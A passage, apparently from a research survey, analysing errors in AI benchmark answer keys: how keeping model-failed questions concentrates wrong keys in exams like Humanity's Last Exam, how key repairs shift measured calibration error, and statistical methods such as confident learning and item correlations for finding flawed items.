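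In professional law and formal logic, however, models matched the key about as often on flawed questions as on sound ones, or more often. *Are We Done with MMLU?* suggests that the models had memorized the questions. The law result may have a simpler explanation, because many of the law questions assume US law without mentioning it, and a model that makes the same assumption will match the key.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Three annotators judged the same questions in five of the worst subjects, and the study measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa on whether a question was flawed was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.64 in human sexuality.

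### Audits of harder benchmarks

Newer benchmarks aim for questions that only specialists can answer, which makes the answers harder to check. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI research agents, used experts and its own software to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It counted an answer as faulty if peer-reviewed research directly contradicted it. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the result, for which FutureHouse gave a margin of 3.7 percentage points either way.

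One of the questions asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the keyed answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that physicists have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that published inventories of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

The exam's organizers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. The revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Part of the gap between 18% and the earlier audit's 29% therefore comes from the counting rule. Neither audit selected questions because they looked suspicious, but both covered only a few fields, so their rates do not apply to the exam's many mathematics questions.

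Estimates of a benchmark's error rate can change greatly, as they did for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before release. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark, reported that a second review of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in twenty. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%. The changelog and the original problem counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* give the breakdown.

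| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The 2024 estimate came from a random sample and was still about eight times too low, if both reviews counted the same kinds of error. Random sampling avoids a biased choice of items, but reviewers can still miss errors in the items they check. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so a human reviewer can easily overlook a mistake. The 2026 reviewers may also have corrected smaller faults, and some corrections may not have changed an answer. The hardest problems had no more errors than the rest, although Epoch AI removed a larger share of the hardest ones.

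OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 programming tasks are broken. Reviewers closely examined only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged.

These rates were measured in different ways. The MMLU audit and Epoch AI's 2024 check used random samples, and Epoch AI's 2026 review covered the full benchmark. Northcutt and colleagues and OpenAI looked closely only at suspect items, so any flaws among the other items would raise their figures. A rate found only among suspect items can't be applied to a whole benchmark. For instance, the comparison of twelve models described earlier found wrong keys in 63 of 69 disputed MMLU questions, but those questions were already under suspicion.

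### Why failed questions have more wrong keys

If a model is truly right 95% of the time on 1,000 four-option questions, and a random 5% of those questions have wrong keys, the expected results are as follows.

| Key | Model's answer | Questions | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 902.5 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 47.5 | Error |
| Wrong | Right | 47.5 | Error |
| Wrong | Wrong, same option as the key | 0.8 | Right |
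| Wrong | Wrong, a different option | 1.7 | Error |

Of the 96.7 answers marked as errors, 47.5, or 49%, are right. Only one question in twenty has a wrong key, but these questions make up half of those marked as errors, because a good model is nearly always marked wrong on them and rarely on the rest.

Now suppose that a benchmark designer wants a harder test and keeps only the failed questions. Haolin Guo gives a formula for the share θ of wrong keys among the questions kept:

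θ = ε × c / f

Here ε is the initial share of wrong keys, c is the share of wrongly keyed questions that the designer keeps, and f is the share of all questions kept. In the example, c is 0.983 and f is 0.0967, so θ is 0.05 × 0.983 / 0.0967, or 51%.

Filtering with a weak model does much less harm. If the model is right only 40% of the time, it fails 61% of the questions, and only 6.6% of those have wrong keys, because most of the failures are the model's own mistakes. Filtering therefore does more harm as models improve, unless the designer also writes harder questions.

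Selecting only the questions that several models fail can raise the share with wrong keys even further. With two models that are each 95% accurate and make their mistakes independently, wrong keys would account for 95% of the questions that both fail. The share would stay at 51% if both models always gave the same answers. Real models share many mistakes, so the actual share falls somewhere in between.

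*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) offers a check on this arithmetic. The study collected cases in which a model that answers questions about images disagreed with the stored labels. In a sample of 100, fewer than half (45) were model errors, while 37 were wrong labels and 18 were ambiguous. The sample took 20 cases from each of five types, so the shares among all the disagreements may differ. The physics audit described earlier likewise traced most of its error cases to the benchmarks.

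### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam deliberately used a filter of this kind. Contributors submitted questions with answers, and several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, tried each question before any human reviewer saw it. According to Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the exam, a question with a short exact answer went forward only if several models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better on it than random guessing.

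*Humanity's Last Exam* reports more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Human reviewers cut these to 3,000, and the organizers later reduced the set to 2,500. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A contributor could earn this money with a hard question, but a mistake in the answer would also cause the models to be marked wrong and let the question through. The contributor might not notice the mistake, since the models' apparent failure would suggest that the question was hard.

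About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed, so f in the formula is about 0.186. If 5% of the submitted answers were wrong and all of these passed, 27% of the questions sent to reviewers (0.05 / 0.186) would have wrong answers. The 5% is an assumption, some attempts were probably revised versions of the same question, and the reviewers will have caught some mistakes. Still, the calculation shows that an error rate like the one FutureHouse found doesn't require unusually careless contributors.

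#### Overconfidence with a perfect key

Keeping only the questions a model misses would distort its measured calibration even if every answer key were right. Suppose a model is 80% confident on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a designer keeps only the 200 missed questions and the model gives the same answers again, its confidence is still 80%, but its accuracy is zero and its ECE is 0.80.

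The effect on a different model depends on how many mistakes the two have in common. Suppose a second model is also 80% accurate and perfectly calibrated on the original questions. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will get about 160 of the 200 right and still look calibrated. If it gets only 80 right, it will look overconfident by 40 points. In general,

apparent overconfidence = average confidence on the kept questions − P(right | the filter models failed)

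*Humanity's Last Exam* acknowledges that models' low scores on it are partly by design. The same caution should apply to their calibration errors, especially those of the models used to filter the questions. The designers chose questions that these models had failed, though the models may get some right on a second try because their answers vary.

The filter is a less convincing explanation for a newer model's gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 80% confident on every submitted question and right on 80% of them would miss 200 out of 1,000. About 186 of the 1,000 would pass the filter. To score only 10% on those 186, the model would have to miss 167 of them but only 33 of the 814 that the filter rejected. The filter could therefore produce the entire 70-point gap, but only if the new model failed almost exactly the same questions as the older models. That much overlap is unlikely,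 so part of the gap is probably real overconfidence, including the usual hard-easy effect. Measuring that part would require the models' confidence on the roughly 57,000 attempts that did not pass.

### A test on vision benchmarks

In a November 2026 study, Haolin Guo measured how strongly filters of this kind concentrate flaws. On ImageNet, Guo could apply any filter to the 50,000 relabelled images and count the wrong labels among those that passed. Guo also used VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs in which each question has ten human answers and the most common one is the official answer. In the table, an official answer is disputed if at most three of the ten annotators gave it.

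| Test set | Items kept | Share kept | Wrong or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | All | 100% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 28% |
| ImageNet | All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |
| VQA v2 | All | 100% | 13% |
| VQA v2 | All six models fail | 13.4% | 53% |

On ImageNet, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the filter halved the number of images. The increase was similar whether Guo made the filter stricter by adding models or by running each model on more views of the image. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model recognized anything present, the kind of image a designer would hope to find.

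The VQA result implies that about 55% of the disputed questions passed the filter, compared with about 7% of the others. A looser definition, which counts an answer as disputed if fewer than half of the annotators gave it, raises the disputed share to 19% of all questions and 66% of those that every model failed.

A disputed answer is not necessarily wrong. For a question about what a man is doing, the official answer, "dissecting worm", came from two of the ten annotators. A model that answered "Examining specimen" failed, although one annotator had written "examining". This item is multi-answer or ill-posed rather than mis-keyed, so a failure filter collects questions like it, which are behind the third view of calibration, as well as those behind the second. The share of questions with disputed answers also depends on format. Under the looser definition, the filter raised it from 0.2%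 to 1% for yes/no questions, and from 34% to 79% for questions that called for neither yes or no nor a number.

Measured accuracy can be nearly right even when many labels are wrong. Guo also examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had misclassified, and found that 32% of those taken from ImageNet had no correct label. On the images that did show an ImageNet class, the best classifier's accuracy was 64.3% with the original labels and 65.3% with corrected ones. The corrections turned 26% of its recorded errors into successes, but they also turned 13% of its recorded successes into errors because it had matched a wrong label, so the two changes nearly cancelled. Many of the classifiers had trained on ImageNet's labels and could have learned its labelling habits, much as a language model can memorize an answer key.

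Two benchmarks in the study had no excess of flaws, even though their designers chose items that models got wrong. In ImageNet-A, one annotator judged 10% of the labels wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet as a whole. In AdVQA, a set of questions written to fool models, 10.5% of the answers were disputed, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. In both cases, people checked the items after models got them wrong. ImageNet-A's annotators kept only clear pictures of single objects, and a question stayed in AdVQA only if at least two further annotators judged that it could be answered from the image.

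Checking can apparently remove these flaws, but only if it is thorough. ImageNet-Hard still contained many wrong labels after 2,280 images with debatable labels were removed. Expert-level questions take far longer to check than photographs, and reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam were allowed to stop after five minutes.

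## What happens to calibration error when the items are repaired

If faulty questions and answer keys cause part of a model's calibration error, repairing them should reduce it. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. The team at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, repaired many of them, and measured the same models' calibration on the old and new versions.

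### Two rounds of review

In the first round, outside experts judged whether each question was clear and complete and whether the keyed answer was right. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. In-house reviewers then weighed both kinds of evidence and kept a question unchanged only if they had positive reasons to think it was sound. 668 questions met this standard.

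The second round covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where reviewers can check an answer objectively. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and models suggested others. In-house experts then chose or combined the best proposals, changing as little as possible and keeping what each question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 may include sound questions but are labelled uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or nobody on the project had the right specialist knowledge.

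Many of the 1,143 revisions can't affect a score because they changed only the worked solution that accompanies the answer. For their tests, Zhai and colleagues therefore counted a question as revised only if its wording or key had changed. They also left out questions with images. The results imply that about a quarter of the exam's text questions had a fault that could change a score. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.04 points on the revised questions and by 9.95 points on all the text questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the last two. Most faults in the answers were plain errors rather than omissions or formatting problems, from 71% of answer faults in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

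One repaired question is about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A small "draft" model proposes the next token t, and the large "target" model accepts it with probability

r = min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t))

The question asked what acceptance rate to expect when the same model both drafts and checks. The original answer was "less than 1", because the graphics chip uses different routines for drafting and checking, and their rounding differs slightly. The reviewers changed the answer to exactly 1, because the drafting and checking probabilities are equal in theory. A model that had confidently answered "1" was therefore marked right instead of wrong.

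The new answer is reasonable, but an engineer who ran this test might well see a rate just below 1. The item may have been ill-posed rather than mis-keyed, in which case the reviewers chose the theoretical reading over the practical one. Other repairs are less doubtful. One medical question described a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, and the reviewers corrected this to the midbrain, where the nerve begins.

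### How the exam's calibration error is calculated

Zhai and colleagues calculate the calibration error with the exam's official code and describe one of its settings, β = 100, as a "smoothing parameter", but it is almost certainly a group size. *Humanity's Last Exam* takes its method from earlier work by Dan Hendrycks, one of the exam's organizers. PyTorch-OOD, a software library for detecting unfamiliar inputs, includes a function that has the same default settings and is credited to Hendrycks's code (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*). In that function, β is the "target bin size". The function sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into groups of 100, and adds any left over to the last group. It then calculates the root-mean-square calibration error described earlier.

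The function's loop also stops one group early, so the most confident answers count toward the total number but add nothing to the error. With 2,150 answers, the error would leave out the 150 most confident.

Published results suggest that the exam's own code does the same. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, report that o1 had an average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8%, a gap of 85 points. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average gap, yet the reported error is 83. Leaving out 100 of 2,500 answers would explain this, since 85 × √0.96 is about 83. This omission makes the errors slightly too small both before and after the repairs, so it should have little effect on the comparison.

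### Results before and after

Zhai and colleagues ran each model five times on every question and averaged the accuracy. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result on the original exam, then on the repaired one.

| Model | Accuracy, revised items | Calibration error, revised items | Accuracy, full set | Calibration error, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 |
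| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% → 48.2% | 70 → 39 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55 → 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.2% → 48.5% | 79 → 44 | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66 → 57 |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 |

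Repairing the items reduced each model's calibration error by 39% to 60% on the revised items and by between an eighth and a fifth on the full set. The models' order hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest calibration error on the full set before and after the repairs, and Grok 4.1 had the highest.

### Why the error fell

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the repaired exam gives a more faithful picture of how confidence relates to correctness. But the fall in calibration error mostly follows from the rise in accuracy, so it adds little independent evidence that the repairs worked. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average calibration gap is its average confidence minus its accuracy. When reviewers change the key so that the model's accuracy rises by 38 percentage points, the gap shrinks by the same amount, even if the model's confidence doesn't change.

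The table doesn't include average confidence, but adding a model's accuracy to its calibration error gives a good estimate. For the four OpenAI models that Han and colleagues tested on the exam, this sum is within three points of the average confidence they report. Here is the same calculation for the revised items.

| Model | Rise in accuracy | Fall in calibration error | Estimated confidence before | Estimated confidence after |
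|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1 | 32 | 79% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0 | 35 | 77% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.6 | 42 | 78% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.0 | 31 | 84% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.9 | 29 | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Max | 34.3 | 35 | 93% | 92% |
| Grok 4.1 | 34.8 | 36 | 91% | 90% |
| Average | 34.4 | 34 | 85% | 85% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 34.4 points and the calibration error fell by 34.3. Re-marking can therefore account for nearly all of the improvement, as the second view of calibration error predicts.

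It also means that the fall in calibration error can't show that the new answers are correct. If the reviewers had simply marked another 38% of GPT-5.2's answers right, chosen at random, its average gap would have fallen by the same amount. Even meaningless confidence values would have improved. Suppose a program assigns each answer a random confidence between 0 and 1. With accuracy a, its root-mean-square calibration error is about

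√(1/12 + (a − 1/2)²)

The random program would have a calibration error of 46 points at GPT-5.2's original accuracy of 14.4% on the revised items, and 29 points at the model's new accuracy of 52.5%. The repairs would have cut the program's error by 17 points even though its confidence numbers were no more informative than before.

A measure of ranking such as AUROC would be a better test. If the repairs gave credit for right answers that had been marked wrong, those should mostly be answers the model was confident in, so AUROC would rise, whereas random re-marking would not raise it. Zhai and colleagues report only accuracy and calibration error for the two versions of the exam.

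In a separate test of whether the repairs changed the models' confidence, average confidence on questions whose wording had been faulty rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points after the repair, depending on the model. Average confidence on the full set barely changed, because most questions kept their original wording.

On their own, these increases in confidence would have made an overconfident model's calibration error larger. The error fell, so accuracy must have risen by more than confidence did. But where the wording changed, the "before" and "after" figures describe different questions, and the new question may have a calibration target that the original lacked. Correcting a key gives a better measurement of the same answers. The results for the revised items include both kinds of repair, but most of the change probably comes from corrected keys, because clear faults in the wording were much less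 common than faults in the answers.

### Doubts about the repairs

The largest doubt concerns the role of models in the review. When strong models consistently failed a question, reviewers could send it back for another expert check. A question with a wrong key was less likely to be rechecked if the models agreed with that key. In the second round, the correction prompt contained other models' earlier responses, and a model had to give the right answer. Experts made the final decision, and Zhai and colleagues say that they treated the models' output only as supporting evidence. But a plausible answer shared by several models could have influenced experts who were unsure. Any such influence would raise the models' measured accuracy and lower their calibration error, whether or not the shared answer was correct.

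The results may hint at this. Assuming the revised items make up 26% of the text questions, GPT-5.2 was right on about 40% of the unchanged questions and 52% of the repaired ones. Grok 4.1 was right on about 24% of the unchanged questions and 43% of the repaired ones. All seven models did better on the repaired questions, and their scores were closer together, with accuracy ranging from 43% to 52%, compared with about 24% to 48% on the unchanged questions.

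One innocent explanation is that the repaired questions are easier. The exam's designers kept questions that models had failed, so a sound question had to be hard to get in, but an easy question could get in if its key was wrong. Once its key is corrected, such a question should be easier than the rest, and most good models should be able to answer it. The repairs may also have made some questions easier by adding missing information or removing a misleading detail. The published results can't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that the models themselves influenced the answers.

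Alibaba's own model did not benefit unusually. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points of accuracy on the full set, slightly less than the average of 9.0.

The reporting also shows signs of haste. The paper describes eight models but tabulates seven. For six of them, the accuracy gain on the full set differs between the text and the table, by as much as 0.7 points. On the revised items, the text gives Claude Opus 4.5 a gain of 32.94 points, whereas the table implies 33.96. These discrepancies are too small to matter for changes of 30 points or more, but they would matter when comparing two models with similar gains.

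### The error that remains

GPT-5.2 still has a calibration error of 28 points on the repaired items. It misses 48% of these questions, so wrong keys could explain all of that error only if nearly three in five of the answers marked wrong were right. That is unlikely, since experts have reviewed every question. Three of the models have calibration errors of 27 or 28 points on these items, about the same as the 29 points expected from random confidence values.

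Their confidence isn't necessarily random, because a model that always reported 80% would also have an error of about 28 points if it answered 52% of the questions correctly. On the original exam, though, when Han and colleagues replaced o3's confidence with random numbers, the error was 36 points, compared with 34 for o3's own values, and the difference was not statistically significant. The other three models did much worse than random, mainly because they were highly confident almost every time.

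The repairs also did not reduce calibration error on the three-quarters of text questions whose wording and key stayed the same. GPT-5.2 was right on about 40% of these, and its confidence seems to have been close to 80%, a gap of almost 40 points. Some of these questions are in the uncertain group and may have faults. A result for the 668 validated questions alone would avoid this problem, but Zhai and colleagues do not give one.

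Uncertain questions make up 28% of the exam. If a model had answered all of them correctly and the key had marked every answer wrong, correcting the questions would reduce the model's average gap by 28 points. That would remove most of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, but Grok 4.1 would still be overconfident by around 35 points. The real effect must be far smaller, because the models already match the key on some of these questions and will have got others wrong.

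Some of the remaining error comes from the question filter discussed in the last section, not from the answer key or the model's judgement. A marking rule may add a little more. In the standard scoring for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the judge enters a confidence of 100 when a response doesn't state one, so a reply that breaks off before giving an answer can count as an error made with full confidence.

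Even so, the repairs largely preserve the usual interpretation of the exam's early results. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, treats calibration errors above 80% with accuracy below 10% as strong evidence that models make things up. If o1 had answered every question in the faulty quarter correctly, its average gap between confidence and accuracy would have fallen from 85 points to about 59, and it would still have been extremely overconfident.

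### Other measurements before and after a correction

Few other studies seem to have measured calibration before and after a correction. The closest is a small study by Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, which used 100 questions from TriviaQA. A program first compared the models' answers with the key, and the researchers then inspected every answer marked wrong. They re-marked four of DeepSeek Flash's answers and three of Claude Sonnet 5's as right, and dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9%, and Sonnet's from 88% to 91.9%.

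Several of the corrections concerned the grader rather than the key. For example, the grader had rejected "Hazell" because the key had "James Hazell". One correction concerned the key itself, which gives ten as the number of Grand Slam titles won by the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but Meyer and colleagues accepted a model's answer of eight. Connors won eight titles in singles and two in doubles, so ten is right if doubles count. As with speculative decoding, the correction depends on one reading of the question.

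Meyer and colleagues report that the audit substantially improved apparent calibration, but they give only the post-audit ECE, which was 2.9% for DeepSeek and 4.8% for Sonnet when the models stated their confidence along with the answer. Re-marking 4% of the answers can move the ECE by about four percentage points, so when the ECE is this low, the audit could easily determine whether a model looks well calibrated. Nobody checked the answers that the program had accepted, so the audit could only raise accuracy.

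One of their results shows that a correction can make calibration look worse. In a second request, they also asked each model for the probability that its answer was true. DeepSeek's average stated probability was 77.6%, which was about 8 points below its accuracy before the audit and 13 points below it afterwards. The marking errors had made DeepSeek look less underconfident than it was, as wrong keys can.

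Correcting label and grading mistakes in GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that Han and colleagues used to check for underconfidence, could lower the calibration error of OpenAI's o1 but raise that of o3. o1 reported almost 100% confidence on every problem, and 96.4% of its answers were marked right, giving a calibration error of 4%. Han and colleagues attribute some of the shortfall in accuracy to mistakes in the labels and the grading. If all of it came from such mistakes, fixing them would reduce o1's calibration error to almost zero. But o3 was 84% confident and 96.7% accurate, so the same corrections would widen the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The wording of the request affected o3's calibration error far more than label errors could. When Han and colleagues asked it to explain its confidence, the error fell from 24% to 9%, with almost no change in accuracy.

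MMLU would be the obvious benchmark for a larger test, because the audit described in the last section produced MMLU-Redux, a re-annotated set of 5,700 of its questions. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports calibration results on both MMLU-Redux and MMLU, but uses them to compare ways of correcting a model's confidence. A difference between the two sets of results wouldn't isolate the effect of correcting the key, because MMLU-Redux covers fewer than half of MMLU's questions and gives every subject equal weight. Researchers would have to mark the same answers with both keys, which they could do with stored answers and confidence values, without running any model again.

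## Whether confidence can reveal a flawed item

Experts need a lot of time to check every question in a benchmark. A faster way to find flawed items is to look for questions on which a model confidently contradicts the answer key. Some of these will have wrong keys, but on others the model will be wrong.

### Why confidence and the key are not enough

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 99% confidence, and 900 of them match the key. The 100 mismatches could all be the model's mistakes, which would make it overconfident by nine points, or they could all be errors in the key. The confidence values and the marks are the same in both cases, so no calculation based only on them can distinguish the two.

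A researcher has to know how well calibrated a model is before using its confidence to judge the answer key. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong and the model gives 10,000 answers with 99% confidence. If that confidence is accurate, the model should contradict a wrong key with a right answer about 198 times, and contradict a right key with a wrong answer about 98 times. About two-thirds of these disagreements would then point to a wrong key. But if the model is right only 90% of the time, the figures are 180 and 980, and fewer than one disagreement in six points to a wrong key.

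It is circular to correct a key using a model's confidence and then measure the same model's calibration on the corrected key. Suppose the original key is perfect, and a model is 95% confident on every question but right on only 70%. If researchers adopt the model's answer whenever it contradicts the key with more than 90% confidence, the model's accuracy on the new key will be 100%. It will look underconfident by 5 points when it is really overconfident by 25. Deleting the disputed questions would have the same effect.

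### Faults that a model could detect

The wording of an ill-posed question may reveal the flaw. Truong and colleagues cite an MMLU econometrics question that begins "Consider an identical situation to that of question 21" but does not include question 21. A model has enough information to detect that question 21 is missing, so its confidence should be low.

A mis-keyed question usually reads normally. In another econometrics question, one option correctly defines a parsimonious model as one that uses as few variables as possible to explain the data, but the key is "Includes too many variables". The only fault is in the key, which isn't part of the model's input, so a good model should be highly confident in the correct definition.

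When a model confidently disagrees with the key, the item may be mis-keyed. Low confidence may indicate an ill-posed question, but it may also flag many sound questions that are merely hard. Nor do flawed questions reliably lower confidence. Repairing faulty wording in Humanity's Last Exam raised models' average confidence by at most 11 points, and Goloburda and colleagues found that models often seemed certain when a question was ambiguous.

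In *When All Options Are Wrong*, Góral and Wiśnios (2024) gave models simple sums with two answer options, both wrong, a fault that should be easy to detect. A response counted as correct if the model pointed out the problem, gave the right answer anyway or refused to choose. Some prompts warned that the right answer might not be among the options, and others told the model to choose exactly one. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

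| Model | One right option | No right option, with a warning | No right option | No right option, told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91 | 22 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 88 | 14 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80 | 99 | 55 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the models usually picked a wrong answer. Their training to follow instructions may be part of the reason. One small mathematics model, Qwen-Math-7B, passed 96.5% of the time, but the version trained to follow instructions passed only 8%. People can behave similarly. In a quiz with 27 ordinary sums and three that had no right option, 14 of 50 volunteers didn't object to any of the three, although the volunteers averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the ordinary sums.

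Góral and Wiśnios recorded which options models chose, but not how confident the models were, and a model can choose an option without being sure of it. Their results are also old and may not hold for newer models. Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They report that 44% had largely disappeared by September 2026 and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared were failures of ability that newer models no longer show.

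Models still differ widely when a medical question has no right option. Some decline to answer, while others remain highly confident in a wrong answer. Newer tests try to separate the possible causes. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) offers the option "None of the other answers is correct" when the answer has been removed, and "There is not enough information to answer this question" when the clinical context has been removed. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses a model to delete details essential to the answer, then poses each question with and without an option to abstain and reads confidence from the token probabilities. This design can distinguish a fall in confidence from a willingness to decline.

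When every other option is wrong, a "none of the above" option gives the question a right answer and a normal calibration target. Few benchmark questions include such an option. Without one, a model that detects a fault can show it only through low confidence, and if researchers compare only the probabilities of four option letters, its confidence in its top choice can't fall below 25%.

### Confident learning

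The 2021 audit by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning, a method Curtis Northcutt had developed with Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang. It suits datasets that sort items, such as photographs of animals, into fixed categories.

1. Split the dataset into parts. For each part, train a classifier on the others and use it to predict the items it has not seen, so that it can't simply repeat labels it has memorized.
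2. For each category, take all the items with that label and average the probability that the classifier gives to the category. This average is the category's threshold.
3. For each item, find the categories whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
4. If this category differs from the item's label, flag the item as a suspected error.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for cats and 0.70 for dogs. A photograph labelled "cat" is suspicious if the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.75, but one labelled "dog" is not suspicious if the classifier gives "cat" 0.85, because it is normally more confident than that about cats.

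The thresholds partly correct for overconfidence, because if a classifier is overconfident about cats, the threshold for cats rises too. But the method assumes that labelling mistakes depend on the categories, as when people often confuse two breeds, and not on the individual picture. The classifier may misclassify an unusual picture that is labelled correctly. Crowd workers confirmed only about half of the suspected errors in the 2021 audit.

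Confident learning doesn't transfer easily to multiple-choice benchmarks. It sets a threshold for each label by averaging the model's confidence over the items with that label, but option B doesn't have a consistent meaning across questions the way "cat" does across photographs. Researchers could set one threshold for the whole benchmark, but that would amount to flagging every question where the model confidently disagrees with the key.

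### Questions that better models get wrong

Truong and colleagues use a method that needs no confidence values. They record whether each of many models matched the key on each question and look for questions on which good models do worse than weak ones. They start from the common practice of summing up a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the results reveal about a model's ability, they show, the results must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

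P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − z_j)))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and z_j is the question's difficulty. Under this formula, a more able model has a better chance on every question. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to do better on the others, and no two questions should be negatively correlated.

A wrong key can produce a negative correlation because it marks good models wrong for giving the right answer, while weaker models sometimes give the wrong answer it lists. Here are invented results for 80 models on a sound question and a suspect one.

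| | Right on the sound question | Wrong on the sound question |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the key on the suspect question | 5 | 15 |
| Contradicts the key on the suspect question | 45 | 15 |

Only 10% of the models that got the sound question right matched the answer key on the suspect question, compared with 50% of those that got the sound question wrong (correlation −0.45).

Truong and colleagues calculate three statistics for each question:

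- **Average tetrachoric correlation.** This is the average correlation with every other question, on the assumption that a continuous, normally distributed ability lies behind each right or wrong answer.
- **Scalability.** This adds up the question's covariances with all the others and compares the total with what chance would produce.
- **Item-total correlation.** This is the correlation between the result on one question and the models' total scores.

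Researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation and had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious in each. On the benchmark where this method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. In GSM8K, a set of simple math problems, the reviewer found 16 flawed questions that an earlier revision had missed.

Many of the flaws were outside the answer key. Truong and colleagues found flaws in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions. Of these flaws, 93.3% were grading faults, like the rejected "4.00" mentioned earlier, and only 3.3% were wrong keys. In a safety benchmark, one prompt used slang to ask for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman. Models that misunderstood and wrote about an actual bird scored better because they avoided a harmful stereotype.

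A negative correlation doesn't prove that a question is flawed, since a sound question may test a skill that otherwise strong models lack. The method also needs a large and varied group of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organizations, because similar models add little new information.

Correlation statistics can't detect a question that every model gets wrong, because a correlation requires some variation in the results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* includes an MMLU law question about a state that makes new candidates collect five times as many signatures as others. None of the 71 models chose the keyed answer, D, and five of the six models whose answers are shown chose B. The question is highly suspicious, but its correlation with any other question is undefined.

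The method is also circular. It treats high-scoring models as more reliable, so deleting every flagged question without review would raise those models' measured accuracy even if the questions were sound.

### When models unanimously reject the key

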